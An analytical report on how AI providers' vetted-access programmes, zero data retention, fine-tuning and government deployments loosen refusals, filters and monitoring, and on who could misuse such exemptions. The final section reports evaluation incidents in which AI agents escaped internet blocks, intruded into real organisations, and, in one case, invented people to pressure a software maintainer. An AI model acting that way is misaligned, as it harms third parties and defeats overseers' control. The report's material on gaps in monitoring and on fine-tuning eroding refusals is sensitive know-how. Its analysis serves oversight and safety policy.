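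- Refusal training remains in force as far as the published terms show, though the benchmark suggests that it stops little of what a red team asks for.
- The cyber filters are still strong under Defense Access, where they intervened in 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access they block mainly the most destructive actions, and under Specialized Access they block least of all.
- Filters for other fields, such as biology, stay on in every tier.
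- AWS's automated abuse detection can still run, but no stored text would be available to check its results against.

No source shows that Anthropic's right to keep flagged sessions from customers with zero data retention (ZDR) extends to Bedrock. If it doesn't, a red team using Bedrock could face only one partly effective layer of protection against most cyber misuse, besides Anthropic's vetting and its rules on logins and keys.

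### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has never made cyber customers choose between verified access and zero data retention (ZDR). In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described a programme that gave vetted customers fewer refusals on GPT-5.5 and gave some of them GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for specialised work. Access didn't include ZDR, and OpenAI called the two "separate". By 30 November the programme had two tiers and was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, but the position on ZDR hadn't changed.

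Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and is open to businesses. OpenAI says that what each tier provides depends on the model.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
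| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with a separate approval |

The same approval removes fewer safeguards on the newer models. A Blue customer that moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to standard safeguards. On Astra, once an organisation has Red approval, its less privileged Blue users can also get reduced refusals. This is convenient for a security department but loosens the link between the exemption and the person who needs it.

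"Reduced refusals" is vague. OpenAI contrasts it with "standard safeguards", so it may cover both the model's trained refusals and the filters around the model. Even Red customers can still run into some safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't specify which layer these belong to, so it is hard to place a Daybreak customer in the grid with much confidence.

Approval alone changes nothing for the customer's users. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until three things have happened:

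1. OpenAI approves the organisation.
2. An administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or, on the API, for particular projects.
3. The request itself asks for Daybreak, through a setting in the API or a switch in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

This exemption is much narrower than one for a whole cloud subscription. A hospital group's public chatbot wouldn't inherit the security team's exemption, because nobody would have enabled Daybreak for the chatbot's project. In June OpenAI still wanted customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. By November they only had to keep Daybreak out of any project that serves outside users.

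An organisation with ZDR can apply for Daybreak, and a Daybreak customer can ask for ZDR. In its troubleshooting help for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI tells customers whose projects use ZDR to check that Private Safety Processing, an arrangement for automated safety checks, is set up, so it evidently expects some customers to have both. This safeguard compensates for combining the two, but the Daybreak terms mention it only for GPT-6 Cyber, not for GPT-5.6 Cyber or reduced refusals on ordinary models. OpenAI may require one in those cases through its ZDR terms.

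Calder would do better at OpenAI than at Anthropic because of Anthropic's limit on internal use. OpenAI lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which the hospitals would give. Calder couldn't let the hospitals use Daybreak themselves, but its own staff could do the testing. If Calder also had ZDR, it could use GPT-5.6 Cyber with reduced refusals and no stored content, unless some other term prevented it.

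Daybreak, OpenAI's programme, is also available on Bedrock, where Red customers use GPT-5.6 Cyber. Unlike Anthropic's programme, it can admit ordinary Bedrock customers, mainly because it doesn't make human review a condition of joining.

OpenAI also warns that a purchase or commercial agreement doesn't guarantee access. On Google Cloud, by contrast, the contract removes prompt logging on ordinary Gemini models. Daybreak customers have to ask for the security exemption and explain what it is for, even if they have large contracts.

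### Vetted access in biology

In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, which covered only biology. In a document from that May, it said its staff vetted these users by hand. No source shows whether they could also have zero data retention (ZDR). If they could, Anthropic's promise to keep monitoring them would mean little.

One of OpenAI's two biology schemes, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* as of 1 September 2026, lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for purposes such as vaccine development and public health work. The applicant must show a research purpose that fits its mission, maintain controls against misuse by its own staff, and report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. None of the headings in the scheme's terms concerns data retention, so the customer's main agreement with OpenAI presumably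 decides what OpenAI stores. The 24-hour rule makes the customer partly responsible for detecting misuse, which would matter most if OpenAI kept no logs.

GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences, is the closer counterpart to Daybreak Red. As of 28 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, each with its own models and biological safeguards. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the more advanced GPT-6 Rosalind Research. It requires additional review, even for customers that already have Discovery.

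OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers. This looks backwards, because frontier biology is presumably where misuse could do the most harm. OpenAI doesn't give its reasons, but it may be relying more on the additional review of Research customers. A single approval for Research therefore changes both the biological safeguards and the monitoring, which is less strict than for Discovery customers. Research monitoring isn't necessarily weak, but OpenAI doesn't describe what it consists of or how it compares with the monitoring of an ordinary account.

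Approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't by itself activate zero data retention (ZDR) or what OpenAI calls Enhanced Privacy. But OpenAI asks applicants to review the available data-handling options in the same application where they explain their research. A reviewer could therefore consider reduced safeguards and reduced storage together, if the choices reach the same person. The data protections in enterprise agreements also don't automatically extend to OpenAI's separate plan for US university laboratories.

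The table gives the terms on ZDR in each programme, with the date on which they applied.

| Programme | Date of the terms | What approval loosens | ZDR on the same traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CVP | April 2026 | Cyber filters | No; ZDR organisations couldn't join |
| Anthropic, CVP | July 2026 | Cyber filters on dual-use work | No; separate workspace with retention |
| Anthropic, CVP | 6 October 2026, still current on 2 December | Cyber filters, by tier | Only with an existing exemption on Fable or Mythos, for internal work |
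| Anthropic, CVP on Bedrock | Same as the row above | Same as the row above | Only organisations with a retention exemption can join |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | June 2026 | Cyber refusals | Separate request |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue and Red | 30 November 2026 | Cyber refusals, by tier and model | Separate request |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | 30 November 2026 | Cyber refusals | Possible with Private Safety Processing |
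| Anthropic, vetted biology users | May 2025 | Biology filters | No published rule; monitoring continues |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | 1 September 2026 | Presumably refusals or filters in biology | No specific term |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | 28 November 2026 | Biological safeguards, by tier | Not included in approval |

### Filters change by field, but logs don't

Each of these programmes loosens safeguards in only one field. Anthropic says that the CVP adjusts only its cyber safeguards, and that those for other fields, including biology, still apply in every tier. OpenAI has separate applications for cyber and for biology. This limits the damage from a bad approval, because a security firm that either company wrongly accepts gets no more help with a dangerous pathogen than any other customer.

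ZDR, by contrast, covers every request in a workspace or project, whatever the subject. Suppose a bank's red team has fewer cyber filters and ZDR in one workspace, and someone there asks for help with a biological weapon. Refusal training and the biology filter apply as usual, but if the filter misses the request, no record of it remains. ZDR therefore removes a layer of protection in biology too, although the bank's security work gave nobody a reason to consider biology.

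Some organisations could qualify in both fields. A pharmaceutical company may have a security team that needs exploits analysed, scientists who work on viruses, and commercial reasons to want nothing stored. The published terms don't prevent it from applying for a cyber exemption, a biology exemption and ZDR. Anthropic advises customers with more than one tier of the CVP to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. If the company separated its cyber and biology work in the same way, no single request would have reduced safeguards in both fields. But ZDR could still cover both workspaces, and a pattern of misuse spread across them would be hard to see.

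Anthropic's July arrangement required the workspace with fewer cyber filters to keep its logs. Those logs would have included a biology request from the bank's red team even if every filter had missed it.

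## What does a fine-tuned or custom-built model take away?

A verified security team that asks for fewer refusals gets them in one field. Fine-tuning can affect refusals in other fields too. A hospital may train a hosted model on its discharge letters only to get better letters, but the training may also make the model less likely to refuse a request for malware. The hospital may not know it has this exemption, which it never applied for.

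### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Developers train refusals into the same weights that produce everything else, so refusals have no separate switch.

Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights, θ, and looks for a change, Δθ, that makes the customer's example answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as choosing the Δθ that minimises

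−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

For each example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction to the model, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. The sum covers only the customer's examples, so if none of them contains a harmful request, it does not penalize a change that makes the model worse at refusing one.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it on 100 everyday examples, and compared the two versions on harmful prompts. In the fine-tuned model, the internal signal for refusing still built up from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rose earlier and went higher. When the researchers copied the final layer's activity from the version trained to refuse into the fine-tuned one, 96.9% of the original preference for refusing came back. The fine-tuned model could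 apparently still recognise harmful requests, but no longer acted on that recognition.

### How much do refusals weaken?

Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model. To represent an ordinary customer's data, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and trained on each for a single pass. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5.

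Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8%, and training it on Dolly raised the share from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama-2, the share rose from under 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. In every case, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals of other requests. A customer who sets out to remove refusals can weaken them much further, and Qi and colleagues showed that both data screening and tests of the finished model can miss the change.

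Those results are now dated, and newer ones differ on how much damage harmless training data does to a model's safeguards. Guo and colleagues repeated the Alpaca test on two more recent open models. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which uses less computing power by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

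| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

Full fine-tuning produced alarming figures, but few customers would want the resulting models. Llama's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is little better than guessing. With LoRA, both models stayed within four points of their original scores, so the LoRA columns are a better guide to a product that someone would use. In those columns, 100 examples did not weaken the safeguards of either model as released, while 5,000 weakened Llama's a lot and Qwen's a little. Extra safety training beforehand did not always prevent this. A Llama model trained on 256 more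 examples of refusals started at zero and reached 24.5% after 100 harmless examples with LoRA.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a practitioner would choose the settings that made the model best at its task. They fine-tuned four small models with LoRA, mostly on tasks with checkable answers such as school mathematics, and asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety usually fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the last pass, when the models were generally most accurate, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Only the smallest model, with one billion weights, became more harmful on average.

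They also found that models trained to answer with a single letter sometimes did so when asked a harmful question, and that the automated judge marked many of these meaningless letters as unsafe. The same error could account for some of the safety losses in other studies, though probably not those found by Qi and colleagues or Guo and colleagues, who trained models on full written answers.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness also rose substantially in larger models, of 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, after one pass through Dolly. The evidence closest to the hospital's case comes from medical models. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety over several turns of conversation, two medical models scored lower than the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion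 weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall effect of medical fine-tuning on safety across several model families. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it was built from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

Harmless fine-tuning can therefore destroy a model's refusals but doesn't always do so, and a hospital can't tell whether its model's refusals survived just from knowing that it meant no harm. These newer results come from open models much smaller than providers' current flagship models, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold at that scale.

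### Three checks, and what each can catch

A provider that runs the training can check for this damage. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks, and Microsoft's ordinary filters add a third.

1. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails.
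2. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often the answers are harmful in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model.
3. Once the model is in use, filters check its traffic. According to Microsoft's *default safety policies*, they are on by default for all models except audio ones.

Microsoft introduced the first two in May 2024, along with fine-tuning for GPT-4. In a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, AliciaFrame (2024) wrote that customers worried about accidentally removing the built-in protections.

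Data screening does little to prevent accidents, because the examples that cause them look harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that such examples can pass through toxicity detectors entirely. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples that, by two published measures, conflicted least with the model's safety training. After fine-tuning on them, the model still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests. Screening did poorly even on openly harmful text in 2023, when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues gave it. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening of such text was possible.

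Catching unsafe models therefore depends mostly on Microsoft's test of the finished model. Its four categories don't include malware, fraud, economic harm or political campaigning, where Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken most. The hospital's model could pass even if it had become much more likely to write malware on request. Microsoft may run other tests that it doesn't describe, and it isn't clear which versions of a model it tests. In 2024 it began giving customers the last three checkpoints of a training run, which are deployable versions saved after each pass through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety was often worst after the early passes, so a test of the final version alone could miss a less safe one.

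A provider could also repair the model as part of the service. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on ten examples of refusals after the 100 harmless examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough. Mixing safety examples into the customer's data during training helped much less in Qi and colleagues' experiments. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 250 to 1,000 safety examples cut the 31.8% rate only to about 20%. The difference may be due to the order of training or to the models used.

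### Why the test should ignore the customer's filter settings

Microsoft uses fixed thresholds when it tests fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Customers can't change these thresholds, and their filter settings elsewhere don't affect them.

Suppose the crisis service on Azure has approval to turn off the self-harm filter and then wants to fine-tune a model on its case notes. If Microsoft's tests followed the service's own settings, neither the training data nor the finished model would get a self-harm check. Approval to turn off one filter would also have removed the check on the model's refusals, without anybody deciding that it should. With fixed thresholds, the new model has to meet the same standard as everyone else's. This puts the service at a disadvantage, because its notes describe self-harm and may well fail the screening. It might have to train on other material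 or do without fine-tuning.

Fixed thresholds keep the exemption from also loosening the limit on harmful answers, but they don't compensate for a missing filter. Microsoft lets customers configure filters for each deployment, so a customer approved to turn them off could presumably do so for a fine-tuned model too, unless the unpublished requirements forbid it. The acceptable rate of harmful answers would be the same with or without a filter, even though a rate that is tolerable when a filter catches most of those answers is less tolerable when the filter is off.

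Microsoft's documentation stated the threshold rule in November 2025, and the rule may have changed since. As written, it covers only the three older models, although Microsoft by then also offered fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 series.

Allowing zero data retention (ZDR) matters more for a fine-tuned model than for a standard one. Many customers use the standard model, so a provider can find a weakness in one customer's logs and fix it for all of them. A fine-tuned model has only one customer, so if its refusals have failed in a field that the test didn't cover and the provider keeps no record of that customer's traffic, no other customer's logs will show the problem.

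### Who can still fine-tune a hosted model

Almost nobody can still use OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning. The company has been closing it in stages, according to its published timetable and *Deprecations*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer create new ones |
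| 23 October 2026 | Removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create new ones |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions |

OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned model running only as long as the model underneath it. A customer that trains a version of GPT-4.1 in December 2026 will have it for only a few weeks, unless it can buy dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sometimes offers after a shutdown. The timetable sorts customers by past use, which doesn't measure the risk they pose. Still, it removes one way an ordinary customer could end up with weaker refusals, and OpenAI's newest models were never available for fine-tuning.

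Microsoft has instead extended fine-tuning for some of the same models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), another post on Microsoft's blog, announced in February that existing customers could keep training both. According to the post, "hundreds" of customers had used fine-tuned versions, which is one of the few public figures for any exemption. Microsoft also supports fine-tuned models after the base model retires, so one with weakened refusals can stay in service there after OpenAI has shut down its own fine-tuned versions. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and could give a misuser much less help than GPT-6 Cyber would give an approved customer.

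In 2024, Google Cloud customers could also fine-tune some Gemini models, and Amazon Bedrock customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, though both offers may have changed since. Where AWS's abuse detection covers a fine-tuned model, it may detect weaker refusals when the model is in use.

### Models for government customers

Sometimes the developer itself makes the altered model. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work in classified environments. Anthropic said these models refuse less when they deal with classified information, and that they had gone through the same safety testing as its other Claude models. An ordinary model might mistake a document marked secret for a leak and decline to summarise it, which would not help an analyst whose job is to read such documents.

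This is a safer way to alter refusals than a customer's fine-tuning, because the developer chose the change and could look for side effects before release. Training a model to refuse less about one subject may still loosen its refusals about others. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it checked for side effects, because only people in classified environments can use the models.

In 2024 Anthropic also announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government bodies, permitting uses such as legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on designing weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. A policy exception changes what counts as misuse but does not remove any safeguard by itself. Filters and reviewers that follow the ordinary policy would keep flagging permitted work until somebody adjusted them.

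When OpenAI announced an agreement in early 2026 to supply models for the US defence department's classified work, it committed to keeping control of its safeguards, providing the models only through the cloud and involving staff with security clearances. The cloud condition matters because a developer can't easily update a filter or withdraw a model once a customer is running a copy on its own equipment. Anthropic's announcement was about how a model behaves, while OpenAI's was mainly about how it would run its models, so the two don't show that OpenAI's government customers have every layer of safeguards and Anthropic's have fewer. An agency could use Claude Gov behind filters that work normally, or an OpenAI model that refuses as usual but whose logs very few people at OpenAI are allowed to read.

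Moving a model to a classified network weakens some of the three layers more than others. The model keeps its refusal training, except for whatever the developer has trained away. Classifiers have to run inside the network, and they go out of date unless someone brings in new versions, which probably takes longer there than on an ordinary service. Monitoring is the most vulnerable layer because, although the agency can store every request and may be obliged to, only people with the right clearance can read the records. If they all work for the agency, the developer learns about misuse by agency staff only if the agency reports it. OpenAI's cleared staff could detect such misuse themselves if their role includes reading the logs.

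## Who could misuse a privileged customer's exemptions?

The provider vets the organisation, but any harm comes from whoever sends the requests afterwards. That could be one of the organisation's own employees, a thief with its credentials, or an outsider who gets in through a vendor or a product built on the model. Vetting an intelligence agency, for example, does little about an analyst who misuses a model on a classified network, because the analyst already has a clearance, a login and a job that explains the questions. The organisation may also have lied in its application. In 2026, several tests showed that the model itself can take harmful actions that nobody authorised.

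Published cases bear on most of these routes, but the companies involved seldom disclose whether the account had an exemption.

### Thieves with a customer's credentials

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate illicit content, and in December it sued ten people, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Steven Masada, a Microsoft lawyer, said the group used "exposed customer credentials scraped from public sources", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme*. *Microsoft Outs Hackers Behind Tools to Bypass Generative AI Guardrails* (Bass, 2025) reports that the group altered what the services would do and sold access to others, with instructions. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

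The stolen accounts probably still had their filters on. In January 2025, Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* accused the group of building tools "specifically designed to bypass the safety guardrails", which would be unnecessary on an account without guardrails. No source shows whether any of the accounts had modified monitoring.

Anthropic has had similar cases. On 1 September 2026 it wrote that some recent misuse had involved "theft or misappropriation of enterprise customers' credentials". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes two cases. People linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In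 spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen keys for a month. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. Anthropic doesn't state whether any of these customers had ZDR or looser filters.

According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, run attacks at someone else's expense, and hide behind the owner, to whom the activity is attributed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests from a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, so a provider has to compare them with the account's normal behaviour. An exempted account offers better cover than an ordinary one because a run of questions about exploits, which would stand out at an accountancy firm, would look normal at Calder.

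Vetting can turn away applicants that handle their AI keys carelessly, but it can do little about keys that leak later, and customers leak them in public code, mobile apps and chatbots. Vetting a customer also doesn't cover its suppliers. In several of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the thieves took the victims' AI keys from their software vendors, so good security on the customers' part wouldn't have been enough.

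Employees can also unknowingly give credentials away. One group that Anthropic tracked sold cheap access to Claude, sent the buyers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. Such a group could steal a vetted company's login if one employee bought the discounted access. The trusted access programmes' rules on logins and keys address theft more directly than vetting does. Customers also enable OpenAI's Daybreak project by project, so a key stolen from any other project doesn't carry the exemption.

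### Employees of the customer

No source describes an employee of a privileged customer using the customer's exemption to do harm. This isn't very reassuring, because such misuse would be hard to distinguish from legitimate work.

Suppose one of Calder's testers has a grudge against a hospital that isn't a client. The tester uses the same account and the same sort of prompt as usual. The hospital's permission is the difference between a penetration test and a break-in, and the model can't reliably check whether the hospital has given it. A filter that has been lifted for Calder won't block the request, and the provider would have to know Calder's client list to see anything odd in the logs.

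So the provider depends on the employer to supervise its staff. Vetting can establish whether the employer does, and OpenAI's biology scheme requires applicants to have controls against internal misuse. Large firms often have such controls. Anthropic found that its enterprise customers had long monitored their own staff for this risk. Customers can still do so under ZDR, since they can keep their own records.

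The difficulty is greatest when the people with the fewest filters also supervise their use. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated warnings go to the customer's own staff. FIS, a financial technology company that tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems, said its warnings would go directly to its security team. FIS may well keep its testers away from the warnings, but a smaller firm might have only one security team to both run the tests and review the warnings.

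### Vendors and products

In April 2026, a small group in a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates this to the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, while eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) dates it to a few days after the release. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group figured out where to find the model partly from details that had leaked earlier. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access and had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

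Anthropic told reporters it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

Access to the model was itself a privilege that Anthropic had given only to a small number of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. No source shows whether the vendor's environment had cyber filters, or whether anyone stored the group's requests. Vetting the partners would not have stopped the group, which got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. This is also the closest case on record to insider misuse, since the contractor presumably already had some legitimate access.

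Criminals have tried to get similar access. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that broke into an AI vendor's evaluation system and took the keys the vendor held for several AI providers. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. The keys it did get let it go on to attack other targets. Anthropic doesn't report what exemptions, if any, came with the keys.

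An outsider can also reach an exemption through a product the customer has built, such as the hospital chatbot that shared a subscription exempt from human review. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their cyber exemptions out of products that outsiders can prompt, but Microsoft's public terms for modified monitoring contain no similar rule. A provider could ask during vetting which products will share the account, but that helps only if it asks again when the customer adds one. OpenAI holds ZDR customers responsible for their users, but this doesn't make misuse easier to find.

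### Applicants who deceive the vetting

Vetting is best suited to catching people who apply in bad faith. It should stop applicants who have no real organisation, no security work to show, or a known criminal record. Anthropic's September report warns that some groups seek restricted models "via AI vendors, evaluators, and trusted access programs", but the cases it then describes involve vendors. No source shows anyone lying to get into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak.

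People who do real security work and also commit crimes are harder to catch. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, the payments would have looked like good references on an application. Anthropic investigated an espionage operation that targeted about fifty organisations, and identified two of the operators as students at a university in China's Hunan province. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. Many honest applicants to a cyber programme would have a similar CV.

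Commercial spyware vendors are also among the misusers in Anthropic's report. A spyware company can be a registered business with staff, premises and paying customers, so it would pass identity checks. The provider has to judge the company's purpose, relying largely on what the applicant writes about itself.

Identity checks also have weaknesses. The Russian-speaking group that attacked the AI vendor also got accounts past automated identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces, and took over sessions that real people had just verified. AI providers may check more carefully than exchanges do, especially at the higher tiers, where they review organisations rather than individuals. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access, which should make deception considerably harder there.

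An organisation can also apply honestly and change later. If Calder were sold, the new owner would inherit the account unless the provider noticed.

### A model that acts without authorisation

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests (OpenAI, 2026; Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In all three accounts, the testers had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do.

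| Tester | What was reduced or off | Internet access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber refusals reduced; production classifiers off | Blocked, but the models got round the block | Models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| Anthropic, with an outside partner | Classifiers and the usual monitoring off; safety training in force | On by mistake | Models gained unauthorised access to three organisations |
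| UK AISI | Developers' cyber classifiers off | On deliberately | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

OpenAI's test is the weakest guide to what could happen at a customer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that the agents rarely gave up and that some tried riskier things the longer they worked. An agent that Calder tells to find a way into a client's network could also face an impossible task, because there may be no way in.

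In Anthropic's tests, the models ran with roughly the protections that would apply to a customer with lifted filters and ZDR. There was no classifier or live monitoring, and the remaining safeguard, refusal training, didn't prevent the intrusions. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which accounts for much of this. But in all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company, it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, and it continued. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions. That is plausible for the classifiers, though it is the company's own judgement.

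UK AISI's case is the only one here in which an outside organisation definitely held an exemption. Developers let UK AISI switch off their cyber classifiers because they regard it as a trusted testing partner. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm and warned against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained episode, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route.

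UK AISI also pointed out that the models weren't commercially available in the form it tested. But selected partners had something close to that form. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes Mythos 5 as running without cyber safeguards for the partners that have access. By then, Anthropic had asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of safety practices, but it was still writing the equivalent for Mythos 5 partners.

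Providers vet applicants mainly for bad intentions and poor security. UK AISI is a government body with its own security team, so it would pass almost any check, and nobody there intended harm. Providers could also ask, for example, whether an applicant's agents can reach the internet and who watches them while they run. Few published application terms cover this in detail.

Monitoring agents isn't enough if people misread what they see. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later.

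### Cases that leave no record

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 stored test runs. The earliest dated from April, and the review began on 23 July. Two of the three organisations that the models had entered told Anthropic they hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. If those runs had been a ZDR customer's traffic, Anthropic would have had no stored runs to review. Under 30-day retention, the April runs would also have been deleted before the review began, unless something had flagged them at the time.

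Some misuse comes to light without the provider's logs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, UK AISI's network monitoring raised an alarm, and the press broke the story about Mythos Preview. But a victim who detects an intruder may not learn which AI account the intruder used. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the link to OpenAI's models emerged only on 20 July, after OpenAI investigated activity on its own systems.

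The known cases of stolen keys are probably skewed in the same way. Anthropic describes these campaigns in great detail, so it presumably had stored traffic or sessions flagged by its classifiers. A thief who used an account with ZDR and no cyber filter would have left much less to describe. Anthropic also chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how often each kind of customer suffers misuse.

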